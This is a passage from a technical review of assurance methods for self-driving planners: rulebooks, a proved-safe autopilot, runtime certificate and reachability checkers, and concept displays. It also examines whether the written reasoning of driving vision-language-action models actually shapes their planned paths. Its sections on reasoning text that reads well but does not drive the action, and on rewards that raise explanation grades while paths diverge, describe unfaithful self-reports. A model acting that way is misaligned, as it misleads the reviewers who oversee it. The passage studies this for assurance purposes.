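Suppose an engineer then adds a minor rule against driving through puddles, ranking it below clearance but leaving it unranked against lane keeping. Clearance now has two rules below it and a weight of 4, while lane keeping still has a weight of 2. On a dry day, neither manoeuvre breaks the puddle rule, yet crossing the line now has a lower error value than squeezing past. A reviewer who sees only the error values couldn't tell that nobody decided clearance matters more than lane keeping.

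The team used this measure to test two simple driving programs in a simulator. One follows a preset path using hand-written control rules, and the other is a learned policy. Search software varied the conditions to find violations in 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports. The table shows the average errors, scaled so that 1 means the car broke every rule.

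| Scenarios | Rule-based program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based program did slightly better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents. This is weak evidence about rules in general, because that program mostly follows a preset path, which leaves it few ways to avoid a crash, and neither program planned with a rulebook. Each program broke at least one rule in more than three-quarters of its runs, but the search was designed to find failures, and even drifting too far from the centre of the lane counted as breaking a rule.

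### Who should choose

Another nuTonomy experiment shows how much the ranking can matter. The planner registers two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is on the wrong side of the road, which avoids blame but makes the impact faster.

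A manufacturer has an obvious interest in the second order. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers. Regulators would set the few highest priorities, and manufacturers would fill in the rest. Singapore's technical reference for automated vehicles already recommends a hierarchy of rules, according to Collin and colleagues.

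Crowd data can inform such a decision, for instance by showing that a clearance distance is too strict, but 65 online workers watching simulations can't settle it. Collin and colleagues expect agreement on the rules and their order to take a long time. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, but a dozen groups form only 66, which a committee could plausibly discuss one by one.

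A regulator could also use the agreed order to judge a finished drive, whatever planner produced it. Xiao and colleagues describe a test in which a drive fails if software can find a better one under the same rules. Applied literally, the test would fail a drive even slightly worse than the best alternative, so they suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

Using a different priority order for each situation would make all of this harder. *ScenicRules* gives sensible examples, such as letting an ambulance on duty put progress above road compliance, or giving more weight to safe distances when the brakes are weak. But seven groups can be put in 5,040 strict orders, and the theorem about safe edits doesn't cover swapping two priorities. The reviewer would also have to check the software that recognises each situation, and what happens if the order changes while the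 car is halfway past the van.

Collin and colleagues see a single rule order for all situations as one of the main attractions of rulebooks, because the car's priorities then don't change from one street to the next. Engineers can often keep a single order by writing the context into a rule, for example by requiring less clearance at low speed. This makes the rules longer, but a reviewer can still read one list from top to bottom. Helou and colleagues call their rulebook by far the most interpretable of the models they compared, though they didn't test whether readers could predict what it would do. Prediction can be hard even with a short list, since the three-rule list that leaves a car waiting forever behind a parked one looks harmless at first.

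## Planners built to be proved safe, and plans checked one at a time

A ranking of rules helps a planner pick the least bad manoeuvre, but it can't guarantee that a safe one is available. Engineers have used proof in two ways to get that guarantee. Some design the whole planner so that one proof covers everything it will do. Others let any planner, even a learned policy, propose plans and have a runtime checker test each one.

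### An autopilot for three kinds of road

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed a rule-based autopilot and proved it safe on any route, under certain assumptions. They treat driving as a few basic operations and sort the situations a car meets into three types of configuration:

- On a road, no junction is in view, and the car only has to stay safely behind whatever is ahead.
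- In a merge, the car joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority. Overtaking counts as two merges, one out and one back.
- At a crossing, the car passes through a junction with traffic lights, a give-way sign or stop signs on every approach.

For merges and crossings, the control policy has a caution phase and a progress phase. During caution, the car drives slowly enough to stop before the sign, the light or the vehicle ahead. During progress it goes, and from then on it only has to keep behind the next vehicle beyond the junction. A clearance condition decides when it may go. At a give-way sign, the condition is

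V·t + B(V) ≤ d

where V is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time our car needs to get clear, B(V) is the distance in which a vehicle can brake from V to a stop, and d is the distance to the approaching vehicle. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, our car needs 5 seconds, and vehicles brake at 3.4 m/s², a value from the paper. The approaching vehicle could cover 69.4 metres in that time and would need another 28.4 to stop, so it must be about 98 metres away.

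If no vehicle is in view, the policy assumes that one is at the limit of visibility, driving at the speed limit. This is sensible at a blind junction, but it can leave the car stuck. If a hedge hides everything beyond 80 metres, the condition never holds and the car waits at the sign forever. The policy has no step for edging forward to see more, as a human driver would.

### From three configurations to any route

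The proof relies on the idea of free space, which is the stretch of road ahead that a car may use. In a safe state, every car can stop within its own free space and meets the conditions for its current phase. Bozga and Sifakis then show that:

1. in a safe state, no two cars' free spaces overlap;
2. during one time step, each car stays inside its own free space, so nobody collides;
3. the next state is also safe, even if a car has moved from one type of configuration to another.

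By induction, traffic that starts safe stays safe for any route and any number of vehicles. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) used a central coordinator to allot the free spaces. In the 2024 version, each car computes its own free space from the traffic rules and what it can see.

A reviewer of this design has only a few short policies to read, but also has to accept a list of assumptions:

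- Every vehicle follows these policies and obeys the traffic rules.
- A separate perception module correctly reports the road layout, the signals, and the positions and speeds of other vehicles.
- The car brakes and accelerates as its mathematical description predicts.
- The car's view never shrinks from one moment to the next.
- Junctions and merges are far enough apart that the car sees only one at a time.
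- Speed limits never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The autopilot updates often enough, which in the paper's example means at least every 200 milliseconds.

The theorem therefore resembles the "utopia" result for RSS, in which there are no crashes if every driver follows the rules. In the give-way example, a driver doing 70 km/h instead of 50 covers 97 metres in 5 seconds, and would reach the junction just as our car was leaving it.

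Bozga and Sifakis call the conditions on visibility, spacing, speed limits and timing "mild". These conditions may be mild on a motorway, but in a city a lorry can block the view at any moment and junctions are often close together. The model contains only vehicles and signals, so the proof doesn't cover pedestrians. The researchers left parking, U-turns and testing in simulation to future work.

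### Four autopilots at the moment of going

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to four open-source autopilots: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They didn't test the proved autopilot itself.

In each test, the car started at exactly the distance it needed to stop. The team varied the distance to the approaching vehicle and the room beyond the junction, concentrating on the values at which a car should switch from waiting to going. The simulator gave each autopilot the position of everything, so the tests covered decisions but not perception.

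Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect, such as a crash, a software failure, or a car that stopped in the middle of a junction. The table shows the share of tests with a defect.

| Manoeuvre | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lane | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Crossing at a give-way sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
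| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

The zero defect counts overstate how well the systems drive. Autoware had no lane-changing defects because it never changed lane in any of its 381 tests, and Li and colleagues also attribute Carla's lack of defects at traffic lights to excessive caution.

Some failures occurred only in a narrow range of distances. In one set of merging tests, Apollo started from a standstill with plenty of room beyond the merge. It waited when the approaching vehicle was 85 metres away and merged safely when it was 95 metres away. At 90 metres, Apollo stood still until the other vehicle arrived and then drove into its side. Random testing could easily miss a fault like that. At 54 km/h, Apollo was also inconsistent. It went ahead safely when the other vehicle was 65 to 80 metres away but gave way when it was 90 to 150 metres away.

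The team looked for the hardest cases, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often these autopilots fail in traffic. Apollo's 667 software failures may be partly due to the link the team built between Apollo and the Carla simulator, although the team says this link doesn't affect the autopilot's internal behaviour. They acknowledge that commercial systems are probably better, but expect them to share the weak point, the switch from caution to progress.

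The results are weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that planners should be traditional, with AI limited to perception. Planning in Apollo and Autoware was already largely traditional, and the tests included no learned policy for comparison. The tests do show that a planner can follow written rules and still fail badly if nobody has proved anything about those rules.

They also show a problem with the proved autopilot. The simulated junction was 24 metres across, with 3 seconds of yellow followed by 2 seconds with every light red. Bozga and Sifakis let a car go on green only if it could clear the junction within those 5 seconds, in case the light was about to change. From a standstill, Apollo needs 5.0 seconds to cover 20 metres and 6.0 seconds to cover 30. So although the safety theorem would still hold, a car that accelerated like Apollo and followed the proved policy would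 wait at that light through every green.

### Making the planner bring the evidence

Aviation has long used checkers that monitor a complex controller. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one that is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. The Simplex architecture is a general version of this idea. A simple, carefully verified controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

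This is harder to do in a car, where perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. A simple backup controller that uses the main perception system will share its mistakes about what is on the road. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a runtime checker should be small enough to verify, step in only when necessary, and prevent crashes across a wide range of conditions. Automatic emergency braking often acts too late to meet the third requirement. A checker that applied the RSS conditions could meet the second and third, but it would depend on perception software that nobody can verify.

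Lidar detects falling snow, so a checker that stops the car for every nearby reflection will keep stopping it on an empty road. A checker that ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10% of the total could miss a motorcycle. A program that can tell snow from motorcycles is more complicated, which makes it hard to verify.

The team, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based their design on the fact that evidence is often much harder to find than to check. The main controller has to submit a certificate with every action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings, and any information needed to interpret them. The sensor digitally signs each reading, so the controller can leave readings out but can't invent them.

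Suppose a car wants to continue along a snowy lane. Its stopping distance is 30 metres, and the checker allows gaps of up to 20 centimetres between lidar points. (Both numbers are only for illustration.)

1. The lidar measures the distance to whatever each of its beams hits, and signs the readings.
2. The controller labels points with few neighbours as snow and discards them.
3. It arranges the remaining points in rows across a rectangle that represents the lane's cross-section, and submits them with a proposal to drive on.
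4. The checker tests whether every point is at least 30 metres away, whether the rows reach both edges of the lane as well as its top and bottom, and whether any gap exceeds 20 centimetres.
5. If the certificate passes, the car drives on. Otherwise the checker blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

A reading from 35 metres away means that nothing blocked the beam before that point. If the points are close enough together, any nearer obstacle that is taller and wider than the gaps would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the branch's points, this leaves a hole in the rows and the certificate fails.

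Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car and used confetti to represent snow. The checker accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented branches, the checker rejected the certificates.

The checker has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, but 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general software libraries, and only 98 were written to produce the certificate. A real perception system would be far larger, so the difference in size could be greater in practice. The team proved by hand that the checker meets its specification. The model car ran a slightly earlier version, which the team says behaves identically.

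They also built a lane-marking checker, which they had not yet verified, and ran it on recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The checker caught several cases in which openpilot had misjudged the lane, though openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. The checker also rejected correct markings that were badly faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the team considers too slow for a production car.

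### What a certificate leaves out

The lidar certificate describes only size and position, so it can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. It can also miss a tall, thin pole. Because it covers a single moment, it doesn't account for a car approaching from a side road. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS conditions for cases like that.

A reviewer should also find out where the limits come from. In the published design, the stopping distance and the largest permitted gap are part of the certificate, and the 32 lines accept any values for them. If a faulty controller could write a stopping distance of 10 metres instead of 30, the proof would still be valid and the car could hit something.

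The researchers' most basic assumption is that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design. End-to-end learning doesn't fit this well, because a single network doesn't produce an argument to check. An engineer could write a separate program to assemble certificates for such a network, but a certificate would show that the lane was clear, not why the network chose the action.

### Checking a language model's decisions

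*SanDRA*, from the Technical University of Munich, checks where a plan could lead over the next few seconds. A language model proposes up to three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane", in order of preference. The system translates each pair into temporal logic and computes every state the car could reach while carrying it out (reachability analysis). It removes the states where the car would overlap with another road user or break a traffic rule. If no states remain at some future moment, it rejects the pair and tries the next one.

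A car travelling at 10 m/s that can speed up or slow down by at most 6 m/s² will be between 8 and 32 metres further on after 2 seconds. If another vehicle might by then occupy any part of the lane beyond 20 metres, the car still has safe positions between 8 and 20 metres. But *SanDRA* defines "accelerate" as speeding up at more than 0.2 m/s² throughout, which would take the car past 20.4 metres. The system rejects that action because it leaves no safe states.

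In one simulated case, the car approached a German junction at 7.7 m/s, and its user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane. This failed because a vehicle ahead left the car with no safe states after 2.4 seconds. The second proposal, to change lane at a steady speed, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, avoided a collision but failed once the system also applied the traffic rules, because the car could not keep a safe distance without braking hard, which another rule forbids without a reason. With no proposals left, the car used its fail-safe plan and stopped.

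The team tested several versions of the system against DiLu, another language-model driver, in simulated motorway traffic. The table shows the results for four lanes of dense traffic. "Likely" versions predict only the most likely movement of other vehicles, while "all" versions allow for every movement within assumed limits.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time in fail-safe mode | Distance in completed runs |
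|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | none | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, likely | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, likely, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, all | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SanDRA, all, with traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

The versions that allowed for every movement also had no collisions in the other two traffic settings. Each version did 90 runs across all the settings, but a run lasted only 6 seconds, which makes 9 minutes of driving in total.

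If the set of safe states is empty, the action is certainly unsafe under the model's assumptions, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that the action is safe. The software treats the car as a point and computes a slightly oversized set, which may include states that a real car couldn't reach. The guarantee for a "verified" action therefore also depends on a fail-safe plan, which the system computes in parallel.

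Checking a plan took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, almost as long as a whole run. A small model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. The software could check all 12 combinations of actions in less time than the language model needed to suggest three. The language model is therefore used to rank actions, which could include accounting for its user's wish to drive faster, and safety comes from the checker.

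### What the reviewer still has to trust

| | Proved autopilot | Certified Control (lidar) | SanDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the road | Junctions, priorities, and drivers who obey the rules | The position of the lane | Lanes, rules, and limits on how others move |
| Sensing | Sensors and perception software | Sensors and their signatures | Sensors and perception software |
| Proof or checker | A proof on paper, and code that matches it | 32 lines and a short proof | General tools for reachability and logic |
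| Fallback | Keep waiting | Block the action or replace it with a safer one | Brake to a standstill |

Certified Control has the smallest checker and the narrowest claim. *SanDRA* can rule out many more kinds of crash, but a reviewer has to trust much more software. Like RSS, it does not catch perception errors.

The fallback deserves as much attention as the checker. In one lane-marking experiment, the MIT checker triggered a stop if it received no certificate for 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time and then stops in a live lane. Jackson and colleagues defend stopping a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is a problem when stopping is dangerous. They mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after a software error, and note that nobody knows whether the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error.

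Even a very low rate of false refusals would cause frequent needless braking across a fleet. Suppose a checker tests ten plans a second and wrongly refuses one in a million. Each car would then brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 such incidents a day. The MIT team suggests combining evidence from several moments, so that one bad reading doesn't stop the car. That would help with a passing snowflake, but less with a faded lane marking, which may stay faded for a kilometre.

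Refusals also reduced the distance *SanDRA* travelled. In dense traffic, adding the traffic rules cut it from 88.6 to 70.1 metres, or by about a fifth. The researchers explain that most runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. Many of these refusals were therefore justified under the rules, and a car that started with a proper gap would probably need fewer. But the system's own rule against unnecessary braking counts any fail-safe braking as justified, so a false refusal can't break that rule.

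A reviewer therefore needs a record of refused plans as well as accepted ones, with enough detail to tell which refusals were mistaken. *MakSafe* (2026) describes a look-ahead analysis that could help. It branches from a single scene into possible futures, separates safe branches from unsafe ones, and identifies the sequence of actions that made a branch unsafe.

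## Explaining a learned planner: concept displays and written reasoning

A runtime checker can accept or reject a learned policy's plans without revealing why the policy chose them. Some developers have therefore built systems that report a reason while the car drives, either by listing concepts such as "close to cyclist" or by writing a sentence. A fluent reason that had no effect on the steering could mislead a reviewer more than no reason at all, so the main question is whether these reports are faithful.

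### A concept classifier inside the planner

Researchers at MIT and engineers at Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature* in September 2026. A learned planner typically condenses its sensor data into a large set of numbers that summarises the scene, and its last layers turn that summary into a trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net goes into the middle of such a planner:

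1. The planner's early layers build their summary of the scene as before.
2. A concept classifier reads the summary and estimates which concepts apply, such as "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. A final stage uses those concepts to choose the trajectory.
4. The car displays the concepts in real time, alongside the trajectory.

Training teaches the classifier to match labelled concepts and the wrapped planner to drive as the original one did. The original network stays unchanged, so the classifier's input is what that planner computed. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the project, reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners.

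The classifier learned from 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used between 70.5 and 423 million. Labelling 130 million scenes by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 360,000 hours, so software almost certainly produced most of the labels from written definitions. If so, "close" in "close to cyclist" is a threshold, like Autoware's margins, and a reviewer would want to know its value.

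### A cone, a cyclist and an emergency brake

Motional put CW-Net on a test vehicle with an experienced safety driver and an experimental planner that had known gaps. On a private track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although there was none. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data.

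The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the driver took this to mean that the planner had registered the cyclist. CW-Net indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have ended in a collision, and later analysis confirmed that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

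From the driver's seat, a planner that ignored cyclists looked the same as one that yielded to them, because the emergency brake stopped the car when the planner did not. A tester who recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed both planners, and would not have discovered the difference until the brake reacted too late.

But the classifier's error rates make the cyclist case harder to interpret. Kenny and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.00 for the concept labelled BIKE. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, so a score of zero means that it essentially never identified a bicycle correctly. A display that never shows "bicycle" won't show it even when the planner is responding to one. A more favourable reading is that the classifier found no bicycles because the planner's summary contained no usable information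 about them, in which case the zero is a finding about the planner. Reviewers can't tell from the display alone which explanation is right, and it took the follow-up analysis of the braking system to settle what had happened.

The 2024 paper reports three track trials as case studies of surprising behaviour; the team dropped a fourth. In the paper's online study, 120 people watched videos of the track events. Explanations raised average scores for understanding the car by 1.58 standard deviations (d = 1.58). This is a very large effect, but the researchers had picked events in which the obvious guess about the car was wrong, where explanations can help most.

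A later set of online studies used real situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, which are a better test of ordinary driving. MIT News reports that the explanations again significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the earlier figure of 1.58 can't be assumed to apply to these situations.

### What "causally faithful" guarantees

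Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. A reviewer can test this by forcing the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero. The trajectory should then change to what the planner would do without a stopped vehicle. This is an advantage over a commentary that a separate program writes afterwards, which a reviewer can't test this way.

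The design doesn't guarantee that a label describes the road correctly. In the cone case the label was false, but if the design works as described, it correctly explained why the planner stopped. An engineer wants to see the planner's reason even when it is mistaken, while a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road may just conclude that the display is broken.

The concept labels may not cover everything the final stage receives. A classifier normally produces a score for each concept, such as 0.62, rather than a yes or no. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, while ten scores with two decimal places have about 10²⁰. Because training rewards the final stage for copying the original planner, it can lead the system to use those extra digits to carry information that no label mentions, such as how sharply the road bends. The planner then receives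 more information from a concept than a person reading the display does. Engineers can test for this by rounding the scores to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the car drives.

The guarantee also depends on which version is running. For a track case involving a concept labelled CLOSE, Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the classifier works in parallel with the planner. The final stage can bypass the concepts there, so the display shows a reading of the planner's internal state but is no longer a cause of the trajectory.

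The explanation covers only the planner. In Tomov's cyclist case, the emergency system triggered the braking, which contradicts his claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". A display that also named the system in control at each moment would have shown the driver the problem immediately.

### Alpamayo writes a sentence first

A written explanation can mention things that the designers of a concept list did not think to include. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and the car's recent motion and output text and a path. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes Alpamayo 1.5 for "safety auditing" and gives a sample sentence about nudging left to leave more room beside some construction cones.

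The training text comes from a dataset of 700,000 video segments, which NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes in detail. Earlier datasets had two faults that the company wanted to avoid. Their explanations were vague ("be cautious"), and they sometimes cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA's annotators therefore worked in two stages:

1. They watched the two seconds before a decision and listed whatever might influence it, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.
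2. They watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15. They then wrote a sentence linking the decision to items from the first stage.

People did this for roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 followed a similar procedure for the rest. For the stopped van on the British street, the matching decision would be "out-of-lane nudge", which means briefly crossing the line to get around a blockage. Annotators may record that the line is solid only if they think this influenced the decision.

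The recorded drivers never gave their reasons. If a driver slowed because a passenger asked to get out, and a pedestrian was standing nearby, the slowdown would probably be labeled as a response to the pedestrian. The model therefore learns to explain a drive as a careful observer would, which is useful but different from learning to report the reasons for its own decisions.

The model writes its sentence before it plans the path. A second network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which cover the next 6.4 seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that, at every layer, the action expert can read what the language model stored while processing the images, the car's past motion and its own sentence. The path can therefore depend on the sentence, but the architecture does not require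 this, and the path can depend on the images instead. CW-Net, by contrast, is meant to require its final stage to base the decision on the concepts.

### Rewarding better reasons

NVIDIA tried to link the model's written reasoning to its planned path with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good sentences and paths. The first reward came from a large model that graded each sentence from 0 to 5 against the reference text. The second came from a simple program that checked whether the manoeuvre in the sentence matched the planned path. The third penalised unsafe paths. The results below are for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

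| Training | Grade of the reason | Reason matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, the written explanations improved a great deal, but the paths agreed with them less often and moved slightly further from what human drivers did. This is a concern for anyone who plans to judge a model by its explanations, because a reviewer who read only the text would have reported improvement on every measure.

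The matching reward fixed the disagreement between the sentence and the path, but the model earns the same reward whether its path follows the sentence or it has merely learned to write sentences that suit the path it would have chosen anyway. Close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA rewarded safe paths directly, and the grade and the match then both slipped a little.

Training on reasons improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the path error was about 12% lower than for a model that learned only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, the car left the road in 11%, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is about one scenario fewer and well within the margin of error. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention,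 though the paper doesn't give a distance.

Writing takes time as well. Of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan, 70 go on the sentence.

### When the reason fits and the path ignores it

A learned planner might explain its action with the sentence "slow down because a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing". A camera image can show whether the pedestrian is there, but not whether the sentence influenced the car. To find that out, someone has to change the sentence, or remove the pedestrian, and see whether the car's path changes. Even if the sentence passes both checks, the car may not have slowed down enough to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

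*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, which it can do without being faithful. NVIDIA's 12% improvement shows that the reasoning is functional. Learning to write about pedestrians may have taught the network to detect them, and it could then drive better even if its written sentences had no effect on its actions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, says the core risk of descriptive reasoning in driving is that the text looks like reasoning although another part of the system produced the action.

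Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the sentence a model had written, fed it back, and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the movement when they blanked the cameras completely. The table shows results for three models on the same 349 real driving events.

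| Model | Path shift when the decision is rewritten | Path shift when the text is deleted | Path shift when the cameras are blanked | Stated left or right matches the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the content of its sentence more than the others do, but rewriting the decision moves its path only about a fifth as far as blanking every camera does. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so that fraction could make a useful effect look small. In absolute terms, a rewritten decision moved the end of the planned path by about 2.1 metres on average. That is plenty if the edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right". If it changed "stop" to "carry on", a car travelling at 10 m/s should end up about 50 metres further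 along, so a shift of 2 metres would mean that the sentence had hardly any influence. The edits included both types, and the average doesn't show how far each type moved the path.

AutoVLA shows the opposite pattern. Its path nearly always matches the direction stated in its text, but rewriting the stated decision changes the path less than removing the text altogether. The text therefore predicts the path well but is a poor explanation of it. One possible cause is that AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and both the text and the path may follow those.

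The figures for left and right probably understate how well Alpamayo's sentences match its driving. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended, but many of the sentences describe small nudges within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right will still end up on the right. Even so, 71 out of 155 is no better than chance, and a reader would not know which sentences to discount.

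Manalu's team also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had cited, then ran the model again. The new sentences no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the text responds to the camera images. But the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new sentences.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) is more critical, finding no measurable influence of the text on Alpamayo-1.5 and calling the reasoning decorative. Its tests inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, including emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, and the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either its cameras or its record of past motion. That finding is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 0.64 metres. The paper also suggests that such models produce language in parallel with the path, but Alpamayo is designed so that the action expert can read the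 sentence. Both papers find that the sentence has far less influence on the path than the cameras do, which is the result that matters most to a reviewer.

### Can training make the reasons faithful?

Foutter and colleagues, several of them at Stanford and one also at NVIDIA, set a strict standard. In a fully faithful model, changing the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, with no other route by which the camera images could keep the car in its lane. Testing this during training is impractical, so they check whether the parts of the output agree with one another. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path. The checks ask:

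- whether the description fits the camera images;
- whether the justification follows from the description;
- whether the decision follows from the justification;
- whether the path carries out the decision;
- whether the path also fits the justification.

Given perfect judges, a faithful model would provably pass every check. But a model can also pass them all while computing its path in a way its explanation doesn't describe. A failed check is therefore good evidence against an explanation, but a pass is only weak evidence for it.

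A planner rewarded for passing the five checks passed all of them in 61.4% of its outputs on German roads, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to reduce path error. Path error rose by about 4%. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Gemini, Google's language model, both labelled the reward model's training examples and graded the final results. People agreed with most of Gemini's labels in a sample of 100.

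They then used image software to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of scenes and adjusted its path appropriately in 15.4%, but it did both, with the path following from the reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, but its planned path steered without slowing down. The planner trained for consistency reached 7.6%, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement and which amounts to about five scenes instead of three. None of the models had trained on artificial images, and the team treats the results as a rough indication. The results are weak evidence of how Alpamayo handles a real cyclist, but they show that a model's words and its path can each respond to a hazard without the other.

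### Features that nobody chose

Engineers can also search a planner for concepts that nobody listed in advance. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examined two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPAD, which propose many trajectories and score each one. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a larger set. They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. Several responded to a car directly ahead.

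They then replaced each feature with its average value and recorded which of the model's scores changed. The features for a car ahead affected the collision scores, as they should, but one of them also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. In the training data, a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the model had learned to treat that car as a sign of a red light. This works in a queue but may fail for the first car to arrive at a red light, because there is no car ahead of it.

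The experiment shows that the feature influences the score, so the explanation is faithful, but the reason is bad because a car ahead isn't what makes it illegal to cross the stop line. A reviewer who only watched this model in traffic might never notice this, because the two usually occur together. Similarly, iPAD's features didn't change when the researchers removed the rear camera, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore what was behind it.

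Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features in GTRS that seemed to do harm. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and its component for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. The progress score fell by about 16% because the model now selected slower, more cautious paths. Adding the autoencoder had itself lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the version that people can inspect differs somewhat from the original model.

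The researchers chose the three features for their effect on the scores and don't say what the features represent. That may be enough for an engineer. In a safety case, reviewers could test the statement "we switched off features 59, 71 and 177", but they couldn't understand it without knowing what those features represent.

### Driver, engineer, certifier

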